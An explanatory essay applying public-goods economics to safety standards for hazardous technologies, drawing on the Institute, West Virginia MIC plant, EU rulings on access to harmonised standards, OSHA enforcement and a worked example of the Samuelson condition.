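# Safety standards for hazardous technologies as public goods

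## Public goods and safety standards: the basic ideas

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that a supplier cannot practically withhold from people who do not pay. National defence is the usual example. Safety standards also look like public goods. They are requirements on how companies build and run hazardous technologies such as chemical plants and nuclear reactors. A rule that makes a plant less likely to explode protects everyone who lives nearby, including people who paid nothing for it and people who never wanted it. If safety standards are public goods, economists can use the theory of public finance, which deals with taxation and government spending, to study how strict a standard should be, who should set it and who should pay for it.

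### A chemical plant and its neighbours

For decades, a chemical plant in Institute, a small community near Charleston, West Virginia, made and stored the pesticide ingredient methyl isocyanate (MIC). MIC killed thousands of people when it leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), named for the Institute plant's most recent owner, describes a worst-case scenario from an earlier owner. If the underground tank had released all of its roughly 250,000 pounds of MIC, the gas could have threatened lives up to nine miles away and caused serious or irreversible harm up to 28 miles away.

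In August 2008 a pressure vessel at the plant exploded and killed two workers. Fire officials advised more than 40,000 residents to take shelter, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The vessel did not hit the nearby MIC tank, but investigators concluded that debris could have struck the piping on top of the tank if the vessel had flown in another direction (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, 2011). A year after the accident, Bayer announced that it would cut its stock of MIC by 80 percent, at a cost the company put at $25 million. The board's chairman at the time expected the change to lower the risk to the public and workers, provided Bayer carried it out carefully (Bresland, *Statement from CSB Chairman John Bresland on Bayer CropScience Announcement*, 2009).

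Suppose three people live on the same street in Institute. One would gladly have paid $1,000 for the smaller stock, another would have paid $10, and the third works at the plant and would rather Bayer had spent the money on wages. All three get the same cut in risk, and none can choose a larger or smaller one. Bayer chose this cut itself, but a legal limit on the stock would have affected the same people in the same way.

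### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people who do not pay from benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of a rival good and a symphony as a non-rival one, and land as an example of an excludable good and the light of a street lamp as a non-excludable one. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good, all of which are found around a chemical plant.

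| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a gas mask | Club good: a leak-warning service that sends messages only to subscribers |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool good: room on the roads out of town during an evacuation | Public good: a smaller stock of toxic chemicals at the plant |

A good can move from one category to another. If the plant sounds a siren instead of texting subscribers, the same warning changes from a club good to a public good. Radio has moved the other way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because broadcasters once had no easy way to exclude listeners and now do. Law and cost matter as much as engineering. Cars, for example, are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the police prosecute theft. Goods can also be more or less purely public. On the strict definition in James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, which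 Buchanan himself calls highly restrictive, a public good is equally available to every member of the community and an extra user costs nothing. A good may also be public only within a certain area. The smaller stock at Institute is a public good for the Kanawha Valley but doesn't benefit anyone in Ohio's far north, so economists would call it a local public good.

### Free-riding and externalities

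Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose two households would each value a new safety valve at $100, and the valve costs $150. Together they value it at $200, so it is worth buying, and if they split the bill each comes out $25 ahead. But a household that leaves the whole bill to its neighbour comes out $100 ahead, and the neighbour loses $50. Whatever the other does, each household does better by keeping its money. Neither pays, and they go without a valve that both wanted. (The numbers are those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a radio station.)

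In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) extended this reasoning to large groups of every sort. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, and members share in the result whether or not they contribute. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will therefore not contribute unless somebody compels them or offers them a separate reward for doing so, even when they all agree on the goal. His best evidence is that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary dues, even though states can call on patriotism, a shared culture and everyone's need for law and order. Olson made an exception for small groups, which are likely to provide some of the good voluntarily, though usually too little.

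The Kanawha Valley fits this fairly well. Bayer projected that a major accident could affect 300,000 people within 25 miles of the plant. If those people had needed to pay for the $25 million cut themselves, each would have owed about $83, and one person's refusal to pay would have barely changed the total. In February 2011, when Bayer was about to resume making MIC after rebuilding the unit, 16 residents sued to stop it. The judge granted a temporary order and required them to post a $10,000 bond, according to the reports that accompany the Charleston Gazette's *Judge extends Bayer MIC restraining order* (2011). Bayer gave up the restart the following month. It blamed delay from a federal safety inspection, according to the Associated Press' *Bayer drops plan for toxic MIC production*. However much the lawsuit contributed, the whole valley was spared about 18 months of MIC production, including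 the many residents who had not sued.

Still, 16 people did sue, which is hard to explain with the theory alone. The economist Sanjay Reddy, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How much does the standard theory of externalities and public goods really say?*, calls the theory's empirical record "mixed at best". In experiments, people contribute anything from very little to a good deal, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her collaborators documented many communities that manage shared resources without waiting for a government. Free-riding is best understood as a strong temptation that institutions and local habits can sometimes overcome.

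An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. When Bayer sold pesticides to farmers, the risk that the trade imposed on people downwind was an externality, and the reduction of that risk was a public good. People often confuse the two ideas, but whether something is a public good depends on how its benefit spreads, not on who made the decision. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard next door produces an externality but not a public good, because the benefit may well be rival or excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that every public good involves an externality. Reddy, writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, disagrees and gives the example of the sunset, which everyone can enjoy and nobody produces. The dispute hardly matters for safety, since somebody always decides how to run the plant, but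 the number of people affected does matter. A factory that endangers one neighbour can strike a deal with that neighbour, whereas free-riding obstructs a deal with 300,000 of them.

### Three meanings of "available to all"

People often describe a public good as available to everyone regardless of demand. This description combines three claims, and one can be true of a good when the others are not.

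One claim made in calling a good public is that nobody can be excluded from it. Olson used only this property in his definition, under which a good is public for a group if the other members cannot feasibly be denied it once one member has it. Exclusion may be physically possible but cost more than it is worth. The inability to exclude people makes voluntary payment unreliable.

A different claim is that everyone receives the same amount. Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory its mathematical form, expressed this by setting the total quantity of the good equal to the quantity each person consumes. His contemporary Richard Musgrave inferred in 1957 that if everyone consumes the same amount, nobody can be excluded. The historian of economics Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, observes that this is in a sense a tautology,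 since anyone excluded would consume a different amount. The reverse does not follow, because an evacuation road can be open to everyone and still provide much less to the people at the back of the queue.

Even the smaller stock of MIC does not protect everyone in the valley equally. *Chemical Safety Board Study Details Potential MIC Leak Impacts* (Society of Environmental Journalists) describes a government study that estimated what would have happened if the tank near the 2008 explosion had lost its contents. Residents within a mile could have been exposed to concentrations immediately dangerous to life or health, and potentially harmful levels could have reached people as far as four miles away. Everyone in the valley shares the same reduction in the stock, but how much this lowers a person's risk depends on where they live. (For some hazards, the amount of the good that everyone shares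 depends on the least careful operator, and economists call this a weakest-link good.) Even people at equal risk would not necessarily value the protection equally. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, compares two people at a plant's fence: a middle-aged worker who chose the spot for its cheap housing and short commute, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

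The last claim is that nobody can opt out of a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a corollary of non-excludability, with defence and clean air as examples. Once a country has an army, pacifists get the same defence as everyone else. But the encyclopedia's own example of old-fashioned radio suggests that the corollary does not always hold, since broadcasters could not exclude anyone, yet any listener could turn the set off. Plant safety is more like defence than radio. Residents can buy extra protection, such as a gas mask, but unless they move house, they cannot choose less than the common level of safety and keep the money saved.

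That matters most to people who stand to lose something when safety improves. In the 2011 case, Bayer's lawyer first told the court that stopping MIC production would immediately cost 300 workers their jobs at Institute and at a related plant in Georgia. He then conceded that he had overstated the effect of a short-term order, though he said a longer one would probably cost jobs. A worker who would rather keep both the job and the risk than lose both could not choose to do so. A standard can be worth having for the valley as a whole and still leave this worker worse off.

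### From public expenditure to safety agencies

The modern theory dates from two short papers by Samuelson, published in 1954 and 1955, the second of which restated the argument in diagrams (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). They set out what is now called the Samuelson condition, which compares the cost of a little more of a public good with the total amount everyone is willing to pay for it. Much of the rest of the theory came from Musgrave. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, he described free-riding in a footnote in 1939, was the first to define public goods by both non-rivalry and non-excludability, in 1969, and published the first version of the four-way table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Around the same time, the United States set up its safety agencies: the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health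 Administration in 1971, the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. These agencies worked largely by requiring others to spend their own money, whereas Samuelson and Musgrave had been writing about what a government should buy with tax money.

### What a safety standard is

A safety standard is a stated requirement for the design, operation or performance of a technology, meant to limit the harm it can do. There are three main kinds of standards, and the plant at Institute can illustrate each.

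A design standard is a rule that specifies what equipment must be used. An example would be a rule requiring double-walled tanks with leak detectors between the walls, like the underground MIC tanks. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the tank, but the rule may hinder the use of a better design invented later.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it, so the company can look for the cheapest way to comply. Fischhoff's example is a standard under which a particular emission may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone who lives at the plant boundary for 70 years. But nobody can observe a risk that small directly, so compliance has to be judged by calculation.

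A process standard prescribes steps a company must take. American regulations required Bayer to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic review of what could go wrong in a unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Bayer had not done this thoroughly before the 2008 explosion, and that operators had bypassed a safety interlock, as they had before with managers' knowledge. Compliance with this kind of standard is the hardest to judge from outside, because a company can complete the steps on paper and remain dangerous.

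Legislatures usually leave the writing of standards to specialist agencies, but industry associations, companies, international organisations and counties write some too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged West Virginia to copy the plant-safety programme of Contra Costa County in California. Judges sometimes end up setting standards themselves. At a 2011 hearing, according to the Charleston Gazette, the judge asked Bayer's lawyer who in the state's environmental department had any idea what was safe in making methyl isocyanate (MIC). The lawyer could not say, and confirmed that no government agency had inspected the unit before the company began preparing to restart it.

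In *Setting Standards* (1984), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that standards manage hazardous technologies effectively only under three conditions. General rules must be preferable to case-by-case decisions. There must be a general philosophy of safety that balances risk against other things and that its supporters can justify on ethical grounds. Finally, the people who draft the standard must translate that philosophy faithfully into operational terms.

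None of these requirements is easy to meet. Sam Mannan, the chemical engineer whom the judge in the Institute case appointed as his expert, had earlier questioned a proposal for federal regulations on runaway reactions. He argued that so many chemicals react in so many ways that a clear rule might be impossibly difficult to write. If he was right, an inspector who knows the plant may do better than a general rule.

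*The Uncertain Logic of Standard Setting* (Majone, 1982) describes two philosophies of safety that led to very different limits on toxic substances. Western toxicologists considered exposure harmless as long as the body's normal defences could cope with it. Soviet toxicologists considered any detectable change from the normal state unacceptable, and wanted to keep those defences in reserve for the unexpected. Majone thought neither position unreasonable, so toxicology alone could not decide between them.

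Even when regulators agree on the principle behind a standard, they can go wrong in translating it into numbers. Suppose they settle on a lifetime risk of one in a million. To find the dose that carries this risk, scientists expose animals to high doses, fit a curve to the results and extend it to low doses. Several curves often fit about equally well, and the choice among them can change the "safe" dose more than 100,000-fold, according to a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee cited by Majone. Two agencies could therefore adopt the same risk limit in good faith and give their populations very different protection.

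## Is safety regulation a public good?

Some of what safety regulation produces is a public good, and the part people care about most is a public good for some technologies but not others. Regulating a hazardous technology can produce five things: researchers' knowledge of what makes it dangerous, a written standard that a committee bases on that knowledge, a lower risk to other people when companies follow the standard, deterrence from inspectors and courts for companies reluctant to follow it, and public confidence in the technology.

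### The knowledge behind a standard

In 1968 a US presidential commission discovered that the slats of babies' cribs were so far apart that a baby's body could slip between them as far as the skull, and the baby would then strangle. According to *Safety Regulation* (Cornell, Noll and Weingast, 1976), nobody had been collecting accident data in a form that would reveal the problem, and the accidents were too rare for parents or the press to notice a pattern. The manufacturers' trade association reduced the gap from 3.5 inches to 3.25 without any systematic analysis. The Food and Drug Administration then paid for a study that measured infants and found that about 5 percent could squeeze through a gap of 2.375 inches, nearly an inch narrower than the industry's. In April 1973 the government made 2.375 inches the legal limit.

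That measurement is about as close to a pure public good as anything in safety regulation. A manufacturer or a parent with a ruler can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Cornell and colleagues call information "a type of public good" for this reason. Once a laboratory has finished a test, telling one more person costs only as much as sending the message. If the laboratory charges more than that, it turns away people who would have paid the cost of informing them, but if it charges no more, it never recovers the cost of the test.

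People can be excluded from knowledge about hazards, but only imperfectly. A magazine that tests products can sell subscriptions, but a subscriber can lend the report to a friend, and the higher the price, the more people will try to borrow it. A manufacturer can keep its own results secret and usually has good reason to, because a firm that advertises the danger of its product loses customers to rivals that keep quiet. Markets therefore tend to produce too little knowledge about hazards and to share it with too few people.

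The same economists extend the argument to the work of understanding information. Reading a report on a suspected carcinogen takes time and training. A shopper can delegate the decision by buying what a neighbour who has read the report buys, as long as both dread cancer equally. A regulatory agency reads such reports for a whole country, which makes it "the ultimate form of delegation". But the more people differ in how much safety they want, the less likely the agency's choice is to suit them well enough to make up for the reading it saves them.

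### The text of a standard

Economists have often treated written standards as public goods too. Bunduchi, Williams and Graham (2004), in *Between public and private*, quote the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who wrote in 1983 that standards are available to everyone and that one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. Berg (1989), in *Technical Standards as Public Goods*, similarly argues that one radio or television firm can follow a technical standard without diminishing another firm's use of it. Extra users even help, since broadcasters who choose the same standard give the owners of receivers more programmes.

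This last point doesn't apply to safety standards. A broadcaster has a commercial reason to use the same standard as everyone else, but a toy maker gains much less when its competitors obey a limit on toxic chemicals, and it can often save money by ignoring the limit itself. Berg's argument shows that the text of a safety standard is non-rival, but it gives no reason to expect companies to comply.

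Non-rivalry also does not make the text of a standard free to read. The organisations that write standards often claim copyright in them and sell copies, and a dispute over this reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). EU product laws typically set general requirements, and the European Commission asks private bodies such as the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) to work out the details in harmonised standards. Following these standards is officially voluntary, but the law presumes that a toy that conforms to them is safe enough to sell, and a company may find it difficult or even impossible to prove this another way. For some products, the law requires a particular method. For example, it limits how much nickel an earring may release and requires companies to use CEN's tests to show that they meet the limit.

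In September 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards. Two covered chemistry sets and other chemical toys, one covered a group of hazardous substances in toys, and one set out a test for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN and its national members. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. It accepted that selling standards was a vital part of these bodies' business, and noted that people could consult the standards for free in certain libraries.

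The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in being able to read the law outweighed the commercial interests. The judges considered this argument first and decided the case on it, so they did not rule on whether anyone could own the copyright. The standards body CEN and its sister organisation for electrical technology, CENELEC, quickly stressed this in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). They may still own the text, but the Commission could no longer use copyright as a reason to withhold these four standards.

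The same court went further on 21 April 2026. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted to check whether cigarettes met the EU's limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, which depend on measurement methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The court ruled that access to those methods must be free, effective, unrestricted and non-discriminatory (Baldari, 2026). According to Clarke-Williams (2026), this applies even when intellectual property rights protect the standards, and the EU is responsible for the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and pointed out that the court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists.

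Most European standards are still behind a paywall. Of the 24,982 standards that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for in early 2026, only 3,614 were harmonised, according to *The end of the "paywall" for standards?* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation. The German standards institute, DIN, offered free access to 446 of the harmonised standards, interpreting "access" as the ability to read them online. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have sued the European Commission over the disclosure of their standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025).

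Free access also creates a new funding problem. Kanevskaia points out in *Is it really all about the money?* that sales pay for much of the drafting. Once anyone can read a standard without paying, its drafters face the free-rider problem and need another source of money. The lawyers who won the 2024 case predicted "a full reset" of European standardisation, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), but that hasn't happened yet. The head of DIN's sales arm told KAN that the ruling had not yet hurt the standards institutes financially, though she attributed this partly to their narrow reading of it.

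Even when a standard is free to read, joining the committee that writes it costs money. Bunduchi and colleagues studied Origo, a British consortium that wrote standards for exchanging data about life insurance and pensions. Anyone could join for a fee, and it had 410 members. But only the 19 insurers that sponsored Origo could set its priorities, and insurers held 8 of the 15 seats in the group that decided technical strategy, although they made up 6 percent of the membership. Standards from such consortia are closer to club goods. Failures in exchanging insurance data don't endanger lives, but the same arrangement would be more worrying for a safety standard that large companies write and small ones must follow.

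### The reduction in risk

The safety of a ladder is a feature of a private good. A ladder with wide rubber feet is safer than one without, and a careful buyer can pay extra for the feet while a neighbor buys the cheaper ladder. The seller supplies the safer ladder only to people who pay for it, and one buyer's ladder is not available to another.

Car safety, like ladder safety, mostly benefits the user. Airbags protect the people inside the car, but good brakes also protect pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought.

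A nuclear reactor's containment building protects everyone who lives downwind, and no household can choose less protection in exchange for cheaper electricity. An engineered pathogen could expose everyone able to catch it, on any continent, to the same level of risk. Reducing the risk is therefore a local public good with a reactor and could be a global one with a pathogen. Some people make a comparable claim about the safety of frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day.

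Part of the disagreement over whether safety regulation is a public good comes from how people use the word "safety". Cornell and colleagues define safety regulation as policies that stop the parties to a transaction from taking risks they would otherwise accept. They use "environmental regulation" for limits on the risks those parties impose on everyone else. Under these definitions, radiation inside a nuclear plant is a safety issue because it is a hazard of the job, while radiation that escapes is an environmental issue because it reaches everyone in the area, whether or not they work at the plant or buy its power. Someone who uses the words this way can deny that "safety" is a public good and still agree that protection from a reactor accident is one.

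The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of risk often come from the same source. In the 1970s, Life Science Products made the pesticide Kepone in Hopewell, Virginia. Many of its workers became severely ill. Its waste killed the bacteria that digested sewage at the city's treatment works, then flowed into the James River, contaminated the whole estuary and caused large losses for the fishing industry. Kepone also drifted into the air that residents breathed. Workers could at least have quit, but the people who fished the James had no dealings with the company.

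Reducing the shared risk can even increase the private one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made farmers stop using DDT and related pesticides because these chemicals damaged the environment. Farmers switched to organophosphates, which are highly toxic to field workers, so a change that protected the environment made farm work more dangerous. The EPA then had to write new rules to protect the workers.

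In the mid-1970s, the American limit on carbon monoxide was 50 parts per million in workplaces and 9 parts per million over eight hours in outdoor air. Cornell and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had borrowed lax standards from outside organisations. The gap is partly defensible because a worker can ask for higher pay or change jobs, while a baby breathing city air can do neither. But this defence applies only to workers who know about the gas and could find work elsewhere.

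### Deterrence

An inspector who might turn up at any plant gives every plant operator a reason to obey the rules. This benefits people who live near plants the inspector never visits, including those who pay no tax towards the inspector's salary. To that extent, deterrence is a public good for everyone in the country.

An inspector's time, however, is rival. A day spent at one plant can't be spent at another, so if the number of plants doubles and the number of inspectors doesn't, everyone gets less deterrence. Deterrence was weak in OSHA's early years. Cornell and colleagues estimated that a large plant could expect a visit about once every ten years. The average fine for the worst category of violation (wilful, repeated or immediately dangerous) was $1,104, or about $110 a year when spread over the ten years between visits. Manufacturers put the cost of compliance for a plant with 501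 to 1,000 workers at $350,000. On those figures, breaking the rules was cheaper unless the company expected several hundred such citations at its next inspection. OSHA issued only a little over 500 in the entire country from July 1972 to March 1974.

Deterrence can also be a club good. Insurers that sold workers' compensation coverage worked hard to set safety standards for the workplaces they insured, and some employed more inspectors than OSHA did. Their inspections protected only the employees of paying customers. Insurers still had a reason to support public regulation, because it was likely to shift some of the cost of this work to the government.

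### Public confidence

Most people can't tell one reactor operator or vaccine maker from another, so an accident at one company damages them all, and trust in one extends to the others. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, observes that safety regulations and certification programmes have tended to change how consumers see an industry as a whole. Every firm gains when the market grows, so firms have a reason to cooperate. In computing, by contrast, a common standard often helped one firm at the expense of another, and the industry had much less success regulating itself.

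Confidence in an industry is non-rival among its firms, and it is hard to exclude any of them from its benefits. A careless company benefits from the trust that its careful competitors have earned, and may well destroy it. Careful companies can protect themselves with a certification mark that only members may use, which turns part of the shared reputation into a club good.

The public benefits from confidence in a technology only when that confidence is warranted. Suppose a government requires warning labels on some hazardous products but has not yet examined the rest. A shopper may reasonably assume that an unlabelled product is no more dangerous than average, or even safer, because the government hasn't required a warning. Cornell and colleagues argue that shoppers could then switch to unlabelled products and end up in more danger than before. Their confidence in the regulator would have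 extended to products it never examined, benefiting the sellers at the buyers' expense.

### Safety as something people can buy

Opponents of the public-good view start with ordinary products such as ladders rather than with nuclear reactors. If people had full, free information about the hazards they faced, dangerous products would sell at a discount and dangerous jobs would pay more. Suppose that better feet for a ladder cost $2 and prevent an average of $5 worth of injuries per buyer. Buyers who know this will pay up to $5 more for the better ladder, so the manufacturer can fit the feet and make a profit. If the feet cost $8 instead, the manufacturer will leave them off, and buyers will be better off with the cheaper ladder. Cornell and colleagues show that under these ideal conditions an unregulated market would minimise the combined cost of accidents and prevention. It would also let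 people with different tastes buy different ladders, which a single standard cannot do.

Real buyers know much less than this, but a government can publish what it knows about hazards and let them choose. The authors thought this worked fairly well for serious risks in products that people buy often. Trade associations can also deal with obvious hazards faster and more expertly than an agency can. Even for the cribs, the authors thought the legal limit was probably unnecessary once the measurements existed, because narrower gaps cost almost nothing and the industry already had a procedure for adopting standards. They complained that agencies spent time on the location of toilets and the safety of matches while neglecting complicated hazards that markets handle badly.

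A more general objection is that showing a good is public doesn't show that a government should supply it. Buchanan's *Which Goods Should Be Public* treats whether it should as a question about institutions, which the theory of public goods can help answer but doesn't settle alone. Companies left to themselves may adopt too few common standards because each ignores the benefit to the others, but a bureaucracy that doesn't bear the cost of its rules may adopt too many.

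I find no way to stretch these arguments from the ladder to the reactor.

People who live near a reactor may not be its customers or employees, so they can't demand lower prices or higher wages in return for bearing its risks. Liability law could in principle protect them instead, since a company that must compensate its victims has a reason to avoid harming them. Cornell and colleagues give several reasons why this often fails. A company can't pay out more than it owns, legal costs can exceed half the damages, and courts treat liability as all or nothing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a company's avoidable pollution caused an illness, making the company pay a tenth of the damages would give it the right incentive, but a court will normally find it not liable.

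The paper concludes that standards are likely to be efficient when many people face the same complicated information, because it is cheaper for an agency to study it once for everyone, and when nobody understands the hazard well, because insurance and liability then fail. Neither argument depends on people sharing one level of risk, so there can be a good case for regulating even ladders. For a reactor, the shared risk is a further and stronger reason to regulate, because the neighbours could not choose separate levels of risk even with better information.

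### People who want less safety than they get

A roofer might want a cheap ladder, and a man living near a reactor might accept more risk in exchange for cheaper power. Safety regulation may frustrate both, but it needs a different justification in each case.

The roofer could use the cheap ladder without making anyone else less safe, so a ban overrides a choice about his own life. In the 1950s, Richard Musgrave gave economists a category for policies like this, merit goods, which he first called merit wants. These are goods that a government thinks people should have more of than they would choose, such as education or school lunches. A government may also discourage goods it thinks people want too much, such as liquor. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, since officials may be putting their own tastes in place of the roofer's. The people who lose the cheap option are also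 often those with the least money.

Defenders of consumer standards can sometimes avoid this objection. The roofer may not know that the ladder is dangerous, so the standard gives him what he would have chosen had he known. Someone else may bear the risk, as when parents choose a baby's crib. Other people may have to pay his hospital bills. But it can be hard to tell whether such a defence applies. In the 1970s, the Consumer Product Safety Commission demanded that Relco, a small Texas company, notify the buyers of 200,000 electric welders and repair, replace or refund the machines. The commission relied on an engineering study that had found hazards in the design, although nobody knew of any injuries. Relco estimated that it would go bankrupt if even 10,000 buyers returned their welders. The commission was correcting the buyers' ignorance if they didn't know about the hazards, but overruling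 their choice if they knew and wanted a cheap welder anyway.

The reactor's neighbour has a different complaint. The government must set one level of safety for the whole area, and the level he wants would give his neighbours less than they want. It isn't claiming to know what is good for him. How to weigh these demands is a question for the economics of public goods, and whether anyone has the right to impose the result is one for political philosophy.

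In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will help regulators much in deciding how safe is safe enough, and considers the consent of the people affected a more promising basis. But nobody can obtain actual consent from a large population. If the plant at Institute had needed the agreement of all 300,000 people around it to operate, any one of them could have stopped it, and if closing it had also needed everyone's agreement, any one of its workers could have kept it open.

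MacLean therefore describes three models of consent that could replace actual agreement. Each can justify more than the one before it, but is also more controversial. Three arguments a regulator might use illustrate why, though they are not MacLean's own categories.

A cautious regulator could judge which risks are acceptable by looking at the risks people already take. If workers accept a certain risk of death for higher wages, perhaps they would also accept a similar risk from a power station that offered similar benefits. This argument is at least based on actual choices, but those choices show what workers would accept only if they know the risk and have other jobs to choose from. Even then, someone who agrees to work on a roof has not agreed to live beside a reactor. The argument also does not cover children, such as the one in Fischhoff's example whose parents could not afford to move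 away from the new plant.

A bolder argument is that people consent to the procedure for setting the level of risk. Citizens elect a legislature, the legislature sets up an agency, and the agency chooses the level. People who lose from one decision may gain from the next, so they could sensibly accept the procedure without liking every result. This argument can justify decisions that no market has tested. However, some people may live near every unpopular facility and lose each time. It is also unclear how much the voters agreed to. MacLean's *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986) says that legislation established most of these agencies, but not so that they could "do whatever they please".

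The boldest argument justifies a decision on the grounds that a reasonable person would agree to it. It can cover almost any decision, including one that affects foreigners or people not yet born, because nobody has to have voted or chosen anything. The lack of actual consent is also its weakness, since a resident who would have accepted a risk has not agreed to bear it, just as a homeowner who would have accepted a fair offer for her house has not sold it. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, as the Western and Soviet toxicologists did, so the regulator may end up attributing its own views to the reasonable person.

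The argument from procedure is probably the best of these for a reactor, because somebody has to choose a single level of safety and voters can remove the politicians who delegated the choice. It is much weaker for a pathogen that could cross borders, because most of the people at risk cannot vote in the country where the laboratory is.

| Part of safety regulation | Rival? | Excludable? | Verdict |
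|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge behind the standard | No | Partly: companies can keep results secret, but published findings spread | Public good once published |
| Text of the standard | No | Yes, through copyright, unless the law requires free access | Club good when sold; public good when free to all |
| Reduction in risk | Yes for a ladder; no for a reactor or a pathogen | Yes for a ladder; no for a reactor or a pathogen | Private good for a ladder, mixed for a car, local public good for a reactor, potentially global for a pathogen |
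| Deterrence from enforcement | Partly: inspectors' time is limited | Hardly, when the state inspects; yes, when an insurer inspects only its customers | Impure public good, or a club good when insurers supply it |
| Public confidence | No | Partly, through certification marks | Public good for the industry; good for the public only if the technology deserves it |

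## How strict a standard should be, and who should decide

The Samuelson condition gives a way to choose one level of safety for people who want different levels. It is hard to apply because it requires knowing how much safety is worth to each person, and people can gain by misreporting this.

### The Samuelson condition

Suppose a plant stores a toxic chemical, and a standard requires it to remove s tonnes of its stock, so a larger s means a stricter standard. Each tonne costs $9 to remove, and three residents, Alice, Ben and Carol, are the only people who benefit or pay. Once s tonnes are gone, Alice would pay 12 − s dollars a tonne for further removal, Ben 8 − s and Carol 4 − s, though no amount falls below zero. With two tonnes gone, for example, they would pay $10, $6 and $2 a tonne.

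If removing a tonne were a private good, like a safer ladder, each resident could buy a different amount. At a price of $2 a tonne, Alice would buy 10 tonnes, Ben 6 and Carol 2, for a total demand of 18 tonnes. Economists call this adding demands horizontally, because their graphs put quantity on the horizontal axis.

But a tonne removed from the plant is gone for all three residents, so the value of removing another tonne is the sum of what each would pay for it. At s = 3, they would pay $9 + $5 + $1 = $15 for a further tonne. On a graph, this means adding the heights of the three demand curves, which is why economists say that demands for a public good are added vertically.

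Since $15 is more than the $9 cost, the standard should be stricter than 3. In general, let Bᵢ(s) be the total benefit to person i and C(s) the total cost. The best standard makes the sum of the benefits minus the cost as large as possible, and at that point a small change in s adds as much to the benefits as to the cost:

B₁′(s) + B₂′(s) + … + Bₙ′(s) = C′(s)

This is the Samuelson condition. Above 4 tonnes Carol would pay nothing more, so the left side is (12 − s) + (8 − s) = 20 − 2s. It equals 9 when s = 5.5. (Adding all three formulas without the floor at zero would give 5, but this treats Carol as if extra safety harmed her. If she worked at the plant and feared for her job, it might, and 5 could be the right answer.)

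At 5.5 tonnes, some of the chemical remains, and Alice would like more of it removed. Viscusi (2006) points out in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that the efficient level of risk is usually not zero. The wording of the American Consumer Product Safety Act suggests the same idea, since the Act targets only "unreasonable" hazards. In *Risk Measurement and Safety Standards in Consumer Products*, Broussalian (1976) complained that no safety law had given a usable definition of "unreasonable", and proposed applying the word to any hazard that would cost less to avoid than the harm expected from it. By that definition a product can also be too safe, though he remarked that this didn't seem to worry the public.

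### Buying safety and voting for it

If nobody sets a standard, Alice will pay for removal until another tonne is worth only $9 to her, at s = 3. Ben values the next tonne at $5 and Carol at $1, so neither pays for any more. They free-ride on Alice, who stops at 3 because she ignores what more removal would be worth to them.

Now suppose they vote and split the bill equally, so that each pays $3 a tonne. Alice wants 9 tonnes removed, Ben 5 and Carol 1. Ben's choice wins, because Alice will join him against anything lower and Carol against anything higher. Economists call this the median-voter result. It requires each voter to have one favourite level and to like other levels less the further they are from it.

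| How they choose | Tonnes removed | Alice's net gain | Ben's net gain | Carol's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase | 3 | $4.50 | $19.50 | $7.50 | $31.50 |
| Majority vote, equal shares | 5 | $32.50 | $12.50 | −$7.00 | $38.00 |
| Efficient level, equal shares | 5.5 | $34.375 | $12.375 | −$8.50 | $38.25 |
| Efficient level, Lindahl prices | 5.5 | $15.125 | $15.125 | $8.00 | $38.25 |

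Voting comes within 25 cents of the best total here, but partly by luck. The textbook chapter *Public Goods*, by Hindriks and Myles, shows that a vote with equal shares is efficient only if the median voter's marginal valuation equals the average. At 5 tonnes Ben's is $3 and the average is about $3.33, so the vote falls slightly short. If Alice lived beside the tank and would pay 30 − s instead of 12 − s, the efficient level would rise to 21 tonnes. The vote would still produce 5, because each person's vote counts the same no matter how strongly they want a higher level.

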